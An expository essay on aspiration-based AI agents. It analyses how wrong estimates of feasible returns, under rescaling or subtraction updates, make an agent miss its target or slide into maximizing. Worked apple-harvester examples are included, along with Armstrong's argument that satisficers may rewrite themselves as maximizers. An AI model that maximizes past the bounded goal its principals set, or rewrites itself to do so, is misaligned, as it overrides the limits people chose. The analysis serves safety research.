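# When an aspiration-based agent misjudges which returns it can reach

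## Aspirations, feasible returns and the two ways an estimate can be wrong

An aspiration-based agent is an artificial agent whose task is to bring the expected value of some quantity to a given level or into a given range. The usual AI agent instead tries to make its quantity as large as it can. For example, a household that eats 21 apples a week might instruct an aspiration-based agent to buy 21 apples on average per weekly trip. A trip that yields 19 or 23 is fine, but bringing home a truckload every week is a failure.

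AI safety researchers became interested in such agents because maximizing a quantity tends to go wrong when it is only a proxy for what people want. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) gives the example of a boat-racing program that learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of racing. An agent with a bounded target has less reason to push any quantity to an extreme.

An aspiration-based agent has to know which targets it can reach. At every step it estimates which returns are still possible, and uses that estimate to choose an action and set a new target for the rest of the task. It can compute the estimate exactly in a toy world, but elsewhere it has to learn or approximate it, and the result may include returns the agent can't reach or leave out ones it can. Either error can make the agent miss its target. Some errors lead it to maximize, which its designers wanted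 to prevent.

### Maximizers, satisficers and agents with an aspiration

Herbert Simon brought the word "satisficing" into economics in 1956 to describe a decision-maker who searches through alternatives until one meets a set level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stays close to Simon and stresses that a satisficer behaves differently depending on whether it has reached its level. Under one learning rule the paper discusses, the agent optimistically tries neglected actions until one meets the level, then settles on that action. A maximizer's behavior does not depend in this way on whether it has reached a target.

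In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, Dumas and Heitzig (2023) distinguish three kinds of agent using the example of an apple orchard. A maximizer harvests as many apples as possible, a satisficer harvests at least a certain number, and an aspiration-based agent harvests that number on average. The satisficer's goal sets a minimum but no maximum, so a satisficer that harvests every apple in the orchard still meets its goal.

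Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, drew a stronger conclusion from the lack of an upper limit. Suppose a satisficer can rewrite its own program. A maximizer of the same quantity would achieve at least as much of it in expectation, so becoming a maximizer is one way for the satisficer to reach its threshold. This is the convenient way if working out a good strategy is hard and self-rewriting is easy.

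A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns the 9 down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, because it meets her threshold, so her expected return before the toss is only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, and her expected return would be 9. Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. They added that a satisficer that commits to a whole strategy in advance doesn't need to rewrite itself, though in Sally's game it would play just as a maximizer does. These objections seem right, but they leave Armstrong with the weaker, still uncomfortable claim that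 a satisficer's goal never rules out maximizing and sometimes requires it.

*Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) explains that if some policy passes a test of the form "at least this much", the maximizing policy passes it too. If the test also has an upper limit, the maximizing policy can fail by scoring too high. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which keeps expected utility between two bounds and is for practical purposes an agent with an aspiration interval. In general it will not turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the upper bound. Armstrong does not present it as safe. The agent could still meet its goal with a lottery between an extreme policy and a useless one.

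Armstrong's route to maximization runs through a goal without a ceiling and, in its original form, through self-modification. A misjudged range opens a different route that needs neither. The agent keeps its bounded goal and its original program, and it maximizes because it wrongly believes that nothing less will reach the target. (An agent might also get someone else to maximize on its behalf. SatisfIA, the research project behind much of the work on aspirations, has put that problem outside its scope for now.)

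### Which returns are feasible

The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the states that may follow. Each transition also brings a reward, which here means only the change in the quantity the agent tracks, called the evaluation metric. This quantity could be a stock of apples or a client's body weight, so more of it is not necessarily better. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which runs from the start of a task to its end. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state, and its expected return is the average return over many episodes in which the agent follows it. The Q-value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards.

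Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024) use a shopping trip as their example in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*. The agent starts at home and can walk to the market, which always works; take public transport, which gets it there before closing time with probability 2/3 and otherwise returns it home with nothing; or stay home. At the market it buys either one or two packs of three apples, and the day ends.

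The feasible set of a state is the set of all expected returns that some policy can achieve from there on. With a single metric it is an interval, and the agent needs only the two ends. Write V⁺(s) for the highest and V⁻(s) for the lowest expected return achievable from state s, and Q⁺(s, a) and Q⁻(s, a) for the same limits once the agent has committed to action a. Both V⁺ and V⁻ are 0 where the episode ends. Everywhere else, with r for the reward and s′ for the next state,

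Q⁺(s, a) = expected value of ( r + V⁺(s′) ),  V⁺(s) = the largest Q⁺(s, a) over all actions a

Q⁻(s, a) = expected value of ( r + V⁻(s′) ),  V⁻(s) = the smallest Q⁻(s, a) over all actions a

The agent solves these equations by backward induction, working from the last step to the first. For the shopping trip, this gives the following limits.

| Situation | Lowest expected return | Highest expected return |
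|---|---|---|
| At the market | 3 | 6 |
| At home, having chosen to walk | 3 | 6 |
| At home, having chosen public transport | 2 | 4 |
| At home, having chosen to stay | 0 | 0 |
| At home, before choosing | 0 | 6 |

Every value between the two ends is also feasible, including an expected return of 1, which lies in no single action's interval. The agent could toss a suitably weighted coin at the start and then either maximize or minimize throughout. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer use this strategy to prove that an agent with a correct model can meet an aspiration if and only if the aspiration lies in the starting interval. They warn against using it in practice, because an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate, with mean temperature as its metric, might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

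The agent's freedom depends on where in the interval its aspiration lies. In one of Armstrong's examples for the doubly bounded satisficer, an agent sees two numbers, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and picks one. Picking blindly earns 1/2 on average, and always picking the larger earns 2/3, the most any policy can get. An agent that has to land very close to 1/2 can pick blindly or use many other policies, but one that has to land very close to 2/3 must come close to maximizing. Slack is the gap between what an aspiration requires and the limit of what is feasible. An agent without slack maximizes, however modestly its designers phrased the goal, and an agent that overestimates the highest return it can reach can run out of slack without noticing.

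With several metrics, the return is a vector and the feasible set is a region in space. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the example of an instruction to buy ten oranges or apples in any combination, for at most one euro apiece. This defines an aspiration set in three dimensions: oranges, apples and money. As before, the feasible sets are computed recursively. An action's feasible set is the probability-weighted average of the feasible sets of the possible next states, each shifted by the reward received on the way there. A state's feasible set consists of everything the agent can get by randomizing over its actions. This set is a convex region with flat faces, and each corner is the expected return of a policy that never randomizes.

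Points between the corners can require a lottery. In an example from *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025), a commuter chooses between a bicycle and a strike-hit train, and cares about both the chance of arriving within 40 time units and the average travel time. No non-random plan gives both a chance above 90 percent and an average below 27, but a lottery between always waiting for the train and trying it twice before cycling does. Main and Randour prove that mixing d + 1 non-random plans is enough to reach any achievable vector of d expected payoffs, provided every plan has finite expected payoffs.

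Finding the right policies is hard because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. With several metrics, computing the whole region of feasible returns is therefore usually impractical, so Dima and colleagues use only the part spanned by a few reference policies.

### How an agent meets an aspiration

The aspiration in state s, written ℵ(s), is the expected return that the agent still has to achieve from there. The algorithm of Heitzig, Dima and Fischer first gives each available action an aspiration ℵ(s, a). This equals ℵ(s) if that value lies in the action's feasible interval, and otherwise the nearest end of the interval. The agent then picks one action whose aspiration is at or below ℵ(s) and one whose aspiration is at or above it, and randomizes between them with probabilities that make the average aspiration ℵ(s). It takes the drawn action, observes the next state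 and sets a new aspiration there.

Suppose the shopper at home aspires to 2.5 apples and considers two actions, staying in and walking. Staying has aspiration 0 and walking has aspiration 3, the closest to 2.5 that its interval allows. The agent walks with probability 5/6, so it gets 2.5 apples on average. After walking, it buys a single pack, the least it can buy. Once the algorithm has moved an aspiration to an end of an interval, the agent behaves exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer.

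Public transport works differently, because 2.5 lies inside its interval from 2 to 4 and the agent can choose it outright. The question is then what to aim for on arrival. The rescaling rule takes the relative position λ of the aspiration in the action's interval and puts the new aspiration at the same relative position in the interval of the next state:

λ = ( ℵ(s, a) − Q⁻(s, a) ) / ( Q⁺(s, a) − Q⁻(s, a) )

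ℵ(s′) = V⁻(s′) + λ · ( V⁺(s′) − V⁻(s′) )

Here λ is 1/4, because 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. A shopper who reaches the market therefore aims for 3.75 apples, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. It buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market two times out of three, the average over all trips is again 2.5.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the expected return equals the starting aspiration exactly if the world model predicts the transitions correctly and the starting aspiration is feasible. Their proof works backwards from the end of the episode. If the agent meets whatever aspiration it holds in each possible next state, the expected return of an action is the expected value of r + ℵ(s′). Because λ is the same for every s′, this equals Q⁻(s, a) + λ · ( Q⁺(s, a) − Q⁻(s, a) ), which is ℵ(s, a) by the definition of λ. The agent randomizes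 between the two actions so that their aspirations average to its aspiration in the current state. The guarantee covers only the average return, so an aspiration of 2.5 apples can be met on average but not on any single shopping trip.

The agent has to recalculate λ at every step. Dumas and Heitzig also studied a simpler agent that keeps the same λ in all states. They describe a small process in which the maximum return is 20 and a fixed λ yields 20λ², so setting λ to 0.5 yields 5 instead of the hoped-for 10.

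There is a more obvious way to carry an aspiration forward, which is to subtract what the agent has already received:

ℵ(s′) = ℵ(s) − r

Dumas and Heitzig call this the "hard update". (If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, it also divides the result by γ.) An agent that follows the subtraction rule aims higher in the remaining steps if early steps bring less than planned, and lower if they bring more. This compensation can drive later actions towards the extremes. An agent that follows the rescaling rule ignores the reward it received and uses only the intervals. The two rules differ only when an action has more than one possible outcome. With a single outcome they agree, because the action's interval is then the next state's interval shifted by r.

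### What each rule costs when the agent knows everything

Dumas tests the subtraction rule on an agent that knows its environment perfectly and aspires to a return of 10. From the start state, chance leads to one of two states with equal probability. On the way to the first, the agent collects 15, so its aspiration becomes −5. It has no way to lower its total, and the episode ends at 15. On the way to the second, it collects 1, then gets the remaining 9 and ends at exactly 10. The average is 12.5. To average 10, the agent would have had to stop at 5 in the second case, but it aimed for 10 because the subtraction rule uses only the rewards of the branch that occurred.

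The error can also go the other way. If the shopper with an aspiration of 2.5 takes public transport and follows the subtraction rule, it arrives at the market still wanting 2.5, buys one pack because nothing smaller is available, and averages 2 apples over all trips. Under the rescaling rule, the average is right but the results vary more, with the agent bringing home 6 apples on one trip in six.

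That spread can become pointless. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer consider a variant that rescales the aspiration twice per step, once from the state to the action and once from the action to the next state. Suppose the agent can buy zero or one apple a day for two days and aspires to one apple in total. On the first day the state's interval runs from 0 to 2, so the aspiration is at the midpoint. Buying nothing leaves an interval from 0 to 1 and an aspiration of 0.5, while buying an apple leaves an interval from 1 to 2 and an aspiration of 1.5. The agent tosses a coin between the two actions so that their aspirations average 1. On the second day it aspires to 0.5 more apples whatever happened on the first, so it tosses again. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, even though it could have had exactly one every time. This is why their main algorithm keeps an action's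 aspiration equal to the state's wherever it can. With that change the agent buys exactly one apple, on one of the two days.

So even an agent with exact knowledge has to choose between a rule that can miss the average and one that can spread out the outcomes. Rescaling seems the better choice as long as the intervals are right, but it depends on them much more heavily because it uses nothing else.

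### Estimates that are too wide or too narrow

An outer approximation of a feasible set contains the whole set and may include returns that no policy can achieve. An inner approximation lies within the set and may leave out returns that some policy can achieve. At the market, the true interval runs from 3 to 6, so an estimate from 3 to 8 is an outer approximation and an estimate from 3 to 4 is an inner one.

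An agent at the market has an aspiration of 5. With correct values, it buys two packs with probability 2/3 and averages 5. If it wrongly believes that two packs contain 8 apples, it buys two packs with probability 2/5 and averages 4.2. The aspiration is still feasible, but the agent falls short because it bases its action probabilities on an overestimate. The same overestimate would also lead it to accept an aspiration of 7, which is not feasible.

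If the agent instead believes that two packs contain 4 apples, an aspiration of 5 is higher than any return it thinks possible. It then follows its fallback rule, which covers aspirations outside the believed range. Dumas's algorithm takes the action with the highest estimated value if all estimates are below the aspiration, and the action with the lowest if all are above it. This is fairly sensible, since it gets as close to the aspiration as the agent believes it can. Here the agent buys two packs every time and brings home 6 apples, the most it can get, although it was told to bring 5.

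When the aspiration lies inside an inner approximation, some policy can certainly meet it, but the agent may still miss the aspiration if it doesn't know which policy that is. With an aspiration of 3.5, the agent that expects 4 apples from two packs buys them half the time and averages 4.5. Its interval was a valid inner approximation, but it had the wrong value for one of its actions. An agent avoids this problem if it builds its range from policies whose returns it has computed correctly, as the planner of Dima and colleagues does. Agents that learn their range from experience, like those of Dumas and Heitzig, lack this protection.

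A learned estimate can also be neither an inner nor an outer approximation. The agent learns the upper and lower ends from different experience, and the errors at the two ends can differ in size and direction. For example, an estimate of 4 to 8 for the market is too narrow at the bottom and too wide at the top. The agent would refuse an aspiration of 3.5, which it could meet, and accept one of 7, which is out of reach.

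## An apple harvester that misjudges how much it can pick

The shopper at the market had only one decision left, so it could not learn from the result. An agent that works over several days can compare each day's yield with what it expected and change course. In an example from the SatisfIA researchers that is small enough to work through by hand, an agent has a week to come home with 14 apples. It can harvest or eat up to six apples a day, so its stock can change by anything from −6 to +6 in one day and from −42 to +42 over the week. The outcomes of its actions are not random.

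Many schedules lead to 14 apples, so the agent needs a criterion for choosing among them. The researchers tried two, both meant to keep the agent from taking extreme actions.

The first criterion penalizes an action according to where its aspiration lies in its feasible interval. The penalty is 4(λ − ½)², where λ is the aspiration's relative position, so it is 0 in the middle of the interval and 1 at either end. If the agent picks a apples on the first day, the other six days can change the total by up to 36 either way, so the interval runs from a − 36 to a + 36 and its midpoint is a. The aspiration is 14, and the agent picks six apples because that brings the midpoint as close to 14 as possible. The agent is an early worker, picking six again on the second day and two on the third, then resting for the rest of the week.

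The second criterion applies the same penalty to the day's yield, which should lie near the middle of what a single day allows. The middle is zero, so this agent defers picking for as long as the remaining days suffice. It is idle for four days. A fifth idle day would limit the total to 12 apples, so it picks two that day and must then pick six on each of the last two days.

Neither criterion works as the researchers hoped, because both agents pick as fast as they can for two days. Adding the two squared distances helps little, because the agent still picks six apples on the first day. The researchers think this happens because the criteria cover only one step ahead.

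Both agents end up with exactly 14 apples if their estimates are correct, and the criterion determines only when the extreme days fall. With wrong estimates, it can also determine whether the agent reaches its target. The SatisfIA researchers did not work out that case, so the calculations for it in the rest of this section are original, as are the formulas.

### When six apples a day turn out to be four

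Suppose the true limit is four apples a day in either direction, but the agent believes it is six and never revises that belief. When it tries to pick six, it gets four. Smaller harvests turn out as expected. The target is still comfortably feasible, because a full week of picking would yield 28 apples. The agent has an outer approximation of its feasible set.

The deferring agent picks nothing for the first four days, as before. It picks two apples on the fifth day, then tries for six on the sixth and seventh but gets only four each time, for a total of 10. If it had known the true limit, it would have used the same criterion to choose the schedule 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 4, 4 and picked all 14 apples.

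The early worker tries to pick six apples on the first day and gets four. Under the subtraction rule, it then wants 10 more, so it keeps picking and reaches 14 on the fourth day. Without randomness, the rescaling rule amounts to subtracting the yield the worker expected, so it wants 8 more apples after the first day and 2 more after the second. It stops on the third day with 10 apples.

| | Subtraction rule | Rescaling rule |
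|---|---|---|
| Early worker | 14 apples (4, 4, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 10 apples (4, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Deferring agent | 10 apples (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 4) | 10 apples (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 4) |

Feedback helps in only one of the four cases. The deferring agent gets feedback too late. Its first disappointing harvest comes on the sixth day, when it has two apples and can add at most eight, so it would end with 10 even if it corrected its estimate immediately. The target became unreachable on the evening of the fourth day, when the three remaining days could bring only 12 apples. Nothing the agent had seen by then contradicted its estimate. Its plan also has no tolerance for error, because it must pick its full estimated limit on both of the last two days. Even a true limit of five apples a day would have left it short, with 12.

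The early worker finds out on the first day, when it still has six days in which it can pick up to 24 apples. The subtraction rule lets it use this ample slack. Under the rescaling rule, it sees the same poor harvest but does not adjust for it. Correcting the estimate at that point would not bring the rescaling agent back to the 14 apples it set out to get, because it keeps no record of that target. Its relative position after the first choice was 44/72. In the correct interval for the remaining six days, from −24 to 24, this corresponds to about 5.3 more apples, so it would end with 9.3 on average.

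Feedback has the same limit in robotics. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) describes a cart that moves towards a wall and replans at every step. At 1 meter per second, with a maximum braking rate of 2 meters per second squared, the cart needs 0.25 meters to stop. If the safety distance begins only 0.15 meters ahead, no command can stop the cart in time, however often it replans. Lee adds that estimation errors matter most when a plan runs close to a limit. The deferring agent's plan always runs close to a limit because the agent waits until it believes it has no slack left.

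The early worker's success does not show that agents should work early. This worker reaches its target by picking as fast as it can for the first few days, even when its estimates are correct. If fast picking causes the harm, for example by damaging the trees, working early is a poor way to make an agent reliable. An agent that planned to pick two apples every day would do better than both, because it would never come near the limit of four and its mistake about the limit would not matter.

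### When the agent thinks 14 apples are out of reach

Suppose the true limit is six apples again, and the agent underestimates every yield sevenfold. It believes that a whole week of picking brings six apples, which is what it can really pick in a day. Its aspiration of 14 is far above the range it thinks it can reach, so it falls back on the action with the highest estimated value and picks six.

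Under the rescaling rule, the agent never stops picking. Its aspiration starts at the top of the range it believes feasible, and the rule keeps it at the top of every later range. The agent picks six apples a day and ends with 42, three times the 14 it was told to get. Any underestimate by more than a factor of three has the same result, because 14 is a third of 42. For smaller underestimates, the harvest grows in proportion to the error, so an agent that believes yields are half their true size ends with 28 apples.

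Under the subtraction rule, the deferring agent also starts at full speed, picking six apples on each of the first two days. This leaves an aspiration of 2, which is within the range it believes feasible, so it goes back to deferring. It picks the last two apples on the fifth day and ends with exactly 14. Hitting the target exactly is partly luck, since an agent that underestimates yields only twofold ends with 16. On the last day its aspiration is still 2, but it takes an action that yields four apples.

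The correction also requires the agent to subtract its harvest from its original aspiration of 14 apples. If it first lowered its aspiration to the six apples it thought possible, it would stop after one day with six.

The early worker does surprisingly badly here. After two days under the subtraction rule, it also wants two more apples. It believes that even its fastest picking brings less than one apple a day, so it picks at full speed, gets six and has four too many. It doesn't believe it can eat four apples in the time left, so it eats as fast as it can, which removes six and leaves it two short again. It alternates between picking six and eating six for the rest of the week and ends with 18 apples. Control engineers see the same kind of oscillation when a controller's corrections are too strong for the system it controls.

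So the criterion that protected the agent against an overestimate makes it erratic after an underestimate, while the other criterion, which failed after an overestimate, now works. A designer who doesn't know the direction of the error can't solve the problem by choosing between them. Underestimates are also a practical concern, since the trained agents in *Aspiration-based Q-learning* likewise began their episodes by maximizing when their learned values were too low.

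### How long a compensating agent maximizes

Both criteria produce lopsided schedules, which might themselves cause the trouble, so an agent that spreads its effort evenly over the remaining time is a fairer test. Suppose such an agent has ten days to harvest 40 kilograms of apples. It believes a full day's work yields 5 kilograms when it actually yields 4, and it overestimates the yield of lighter days by the same 25%. Its minimum harvest is zero.

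On the first day the harvester aims for 4 kilograms, which it believes is 80 percent of a full day's work, but it picks only 3.2. Under the subtraction rule its target is now 36.8 kilograms over the remaining nine days, so it works slightly harder on the second day, falls short again, and so on.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (kg) | 3.20 | 3.27 | 3.35 | 3.45 | 3.56 | 3.71 | 3.89 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

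The agent spends the last three days at full capacity and ends with 36.4 kilograms. Under the rescaling rule, it would work at 80 percent every day and end with 32.

For the general case, let u be the share of the episode still to come, which falls from 1 to 0, and measure returns as fractions of the true maximum for the whole episode. The agent can then still get at most u. If it inflates the value of every action by a factor of 1 + ε, it believes it can get up to (1 + ε)u. If it starts at relative position λ in the range it believes it can reach, its starting aspiration is λ(1 + ε).

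At any later moment, the agent's relative position ℓ is its remaining aspiration ℵ divided by the maximum it believes possible. Since it spreads its effort evenly, it works at a fraction ℓ of full capacity, and its true return per unit of time is also ℓ. Under the subtraction rule, the aspiration shrinks by exactly that amount:

dℵ/du = ℓ = ℵ / ( (1 + ε)u )

The solution that starts from λ(1 + ε) is

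ℵ(u) = λ(1 + ε) · u^(1/(1+ε))

and dividing by (1 + ε)u gives the relative position:

ℓ(u) = λ · u^(−ε/(1+ε))

If ε is 0, the exponent is 0 and the agent works at the same pace throughout. If ε is positive, ℓ rises as the remaining time shrinks, slowly at first and then faster. It reaches 1 when

u = λ^((1+ε)/ε)

The agent maximizes from that point until the end of the episode, so the formula gives the share of the episode it spends maximizing. If u* is this share, the total return is (1 + ε)λ − εu*. Under the rescaling rule, the relative position never changes and the total return is λ.

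The table gives some values. All returns are percentages of the true maximum.

| Overestimate ε | Starting position λ | Target | Share of episode spent maximizing | Return, subtraction | Return, rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.05% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 88% | 9% | 87% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 3% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 100% | 33% | 92% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 112.5% | 59% | 98% | 90% |
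| 0.50 | 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 120% | 51% | 94% | 80% |

The ten-day harvest is the case with ε = 0.25 and λ = 0.8. The formula gives 33 percent of the episode and 92 percent of the maximum, while the day-by-day calculation gives three days out of ten and 91 percent.

In some rows the target exceeds 100 percent, which means that no policy could have met it. This happens when λ(1 + ε) is greater than 1, so an aspiration is infeasible from the start if

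λ > 1/(1 + ε)

With an overestimate of 25 percent, the threshold is 0.8. The ten-day target of 40 kilograms was exactly the true maximum, so it left no slack. The person who set it at 80 percent of the believed maximum presumably thought it left a fifth of the range. Correcting the agent's estimate on the first morning would only have made it maximize from the first day instead of the eighth. To prevent it from maximizing, someone would also have had to lower the target.

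The situation is much better at λ = 0.5. A correctly informed agent would work at 62.5 percent of capacity throughout. The misinformed agent starts at 50 percent, gradually speeds up, and maximizes only for the last 3 percent of the episode.

If the agent instead underestimates yields (negative ε), its relative position falls over time, as long as it believes its aspiration is feasible. For example, an agent that underestimates yields by a quarter and starts at λ = 0.8 has a target of 60 percent of the true maximum. It starts picking at 80 percent of capacity, which is too fast, then slows down and ends on target. Under the rescaling rule, it keeps its initial pace and overshoots the target, reaching 80 percent of the true maximum.

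All of this assumes an agent that spreads its effort evenly, makes the same proportional error about every action and never learns from the shortfall. Few real agents do exactly this. An agent that defers effort would maximize for longer, and one that corrects its estimates early could stop maximizing sooner if its target is feasible.

### The case for compensating

The same formulas can also support the subtraction rule. The agent misses its target by ελ under rescaling and by ελ^((1+ε)/ε) under subtraction, so compensation leaves a fraction λ^(1/ε) of the error. With a 25 percent overestimate and a starting position in the middle of the range (λ = 0.5), this fraction is 1/16, so the agent repairs about 94 percent of the error by working at full capacity for 3 percent of the time. At λ = 0.8, where there is less slack, it repairs only 59 percent and has to maximize for a third of the episode.

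An agent that subtracts what it has received and spreads the rest over the remaining time does much the same thing as model predictive control, the usual method for controlling robots and industrial plants under constraints. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this method as a way of getting feedback out of repeated planning. The controller plans a whole sequence of actions, carries out only the first, measures where it has ended up and plans again.

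Sellers with limited stock face a similar problem, and recalculating provably helps them. *Constant Regret Re-solving Heuristics for Price-based Revenue Management* (2020) compares two ways of setting prices when stock is scarce. If a seller fixes one price at the start, the loss relative to the best possible policy typically grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of periods. If the seller instead recalculates the price every period from the remaining stock and time, the loss stays constant however long the season is. But the seller in this result already knows how demand depends on price, so recalculating only evens out chance fluctuations around a correct forecast.

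The harvester's forecast is wrong, which is closer to the setting of *On the accuracy of the model predictive control method* (Angelov, Domínguez Corella and Veliov, 2025). The paper studies a controller that replans over a shrinking horizon while its predictions, measurements and solutions of the planning problem may all be inaccurate. If these errors are small enough and the problem meets certain regularity conditions, the distance from the ideal control depends on the average error over all steps. One bad prediction among many good ones therefore does little damage. This is less reassuring for the harvester, because it makes the same error every day, so its average error is as large as each single error.

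More frequent correction isn't always better, either. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) reports simulations in which a decision-maker allocates limited resources over 32,000 rounds. When it replanned every round, it fell short of the benchmark by about 101 on average. When it had a one-in-five chance of replanning each round, the shortfall was 16, and with a carefully designed schedule of infrequent replanning it was below 6. The result covers only one kind of problem, but it shows that replanning can sometimes do harm.

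The harvester's last days look much like a failure that control engineers call "windup". Many controllers add up past errors and push harder as the sum grows. If the motor or valve is already at its limit, pushing harder has no effect, and the sum keeps growing. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) explains how windup can destabilize the system. According to *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026), windup is a routine operating condition in robotics and leads to overshoot and a long recovery once the motor leaves its limit. The harvester does not overshoot, though, because its accumulated shortfall is the part of its task that it still has to do, and it stops when it has enough apples.

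The engineers' remedy still applies. A common one, back-calculation, measures how much of the command the motor could not carry out and uses that difference to reduce the accumulated error. A harvester could similarly write off half its shortfall by subtracting, each day, the average of what it expected and what it received. In the case with ε = 0.25 and λ = 0.8, it would then maximize for the last 11 percent of the episode instead of the last 33 percent, and it would deliver 88 percent of the maximum instead of 92. That seems a good trade if the designer is worried about maximizing. Writing off the whole shortfall gives the rescaling rule again, with no maximizing and a return of 80 percent.

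### How large an error margin has to be

An error margin would deal with the problem before the episode starts. If the agent's overestimate is at most ε, it should accept no aspiration above 1/(1 + ε) of its believed maximum. This rules out infeasible targets but not maximizing, since an agent exactly at the threshold has no slack. A designer who wants the agent to maximize for at most a share m of the episode has to solve the earlier formula for λ, which gives

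λ ≤ m^(ε/(1+ε))

The limits become strict quickly.

| Overestimate ε | Highest λ for a feasible target | Highest λ for maximizing at most 5% of the time | Highest λ for maximizing at most 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Agents that learn the highest feasible return tend to overestimate it, even if their individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose five actions are each worth 4, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. An agent that takes the largest estimate as the maximum will put it at 4.94 on average, which is 23 percent too high. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes how this "maximization bias" spreads in Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of an action from the best estimated value in the next state. An inflated estimate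 in one state inflates the estimates in the states that lead to it. By the same logic, an agent that learns the lowest feasible return by taking minima tends to underestimate it. Without correction, this way of learning therefore tends to produce an outer approximation of the feasible range at both ends.

One way to reduce the bias is to select the best action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a version of this method called Double DQN cut overestimation by a factor of three to five on 49 Atari games. Nagarajan and colleagues found that overestimation persists in Double DQN because its two sets of estimates remain correlated. Their method trains the two sets separately and reduces overestimation further. A more drastic approach is to take the lower of two estimates, which tends to produce underestimates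 instead. A moderate underestimate may be harmless for an agent that only maximizes, as long as the best action still looks best. But an agent with an aspiration then risks maximizing at the beginning of the episode instead of at the end.

Larger errors are plausible too. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities under conditions where no placement policy could raise employment above the level of random assignment. They then applied a common procedure, which fits a predictive model to past data, searches for the best policy according to that model, and uses a model to estimate how well the policy will do. The estimated gain was around 60 percent. If an agent took this as its estimate of the highest feasible return, ε would be 0.6, and a target of 63 percent of its believed maximum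 would already equal the true maximum.

The refugee example involves no sequence of steps and no aspiration, so the figure is only a rough guide to what can happen. But the study also bears on how to measure ε. Bastani and colleagues show that the inflation can occur even when the model predicts new data accurately and gives stable results, and when researchers use separate samples to find the policy and to evaluate it. The search favors policies whose value the model overestimates. A designer who bases the margin on the model's average error will therefore probably make it too small. The relevant error is the one for policies near the top of the range, which the agent has often never tried.

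Engineers who can bound their errors routinely use margins. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) describes a controller that doesn't know the exact state of the system it controls. Its designers calculate a worst-case bound on the error and tighten the limits in the planning problem accordingly, so that the true state stays within the original limits. Lee points out that this protection depends on how accurate the assumed bound is.

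A safety margin would have been enough for the deferring apple harvester. If it had known that it overestimated the daily limit by half, it could have divided its estimate of six by 1.5 to get the correct four. Without knowing the exact error, it could still have planned as if it could pick only three apples a day. Its schedule would then have been 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, which works for any true limit of three or more. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* mentions a similar option, which uses two moderate reference policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones to define the ends of the interval. The drawback of the margin is that the agent would consider 21 apples the most it can get, when the orchard would have allowed 28.

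This drawback can become a safety problem, because an agent with a margin deliberately underestimates what is feasible. If it receives an aspiration outside its reduced range and falls back on its best action, it will maximize, just as the harvester did when it judged 14 apples to be out of reach. A wider margin makes this more likely. The fallback rule therefore has to change along with the range.

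Replanning controllers also need such a rule. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) notes that no feasible plan may exist when prediction errors are large or the system is close to a limit, and that replanning can then break down. It lets the planned outputs exceed their limits when necessary, so that the controller always has a plan. Lee lists other responses, such as continuing with an already verified plan, switching to a backup controller or coming to a controlled stop, and warns that none of them is safe from every state. The harvester could aim for the nearest return inside its reduced range and report that it expects to miss the target. If asked for 25 apples, it would tell its owner in advance that it expects to fall short, then pick three a day and bring home 21.

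## Aspiration-based Q-learning, where the learned range was too low

The harvesters' error stayed the same throughout the episode, but an agent that learns from experience updates its estimates as it trains, so it may misjudge its range badly at first and hardly at all later. The most direct evidence on this comes from early experiments that Clément Dumas ran in 2023 under Jobst Heitzig's supervision. Dumas's summary page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes the project as a final-year bachelor's internship at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Dumas concluded that the agents were not yet stable enough to replace maximizing ones.

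### Three value functions and a fallback

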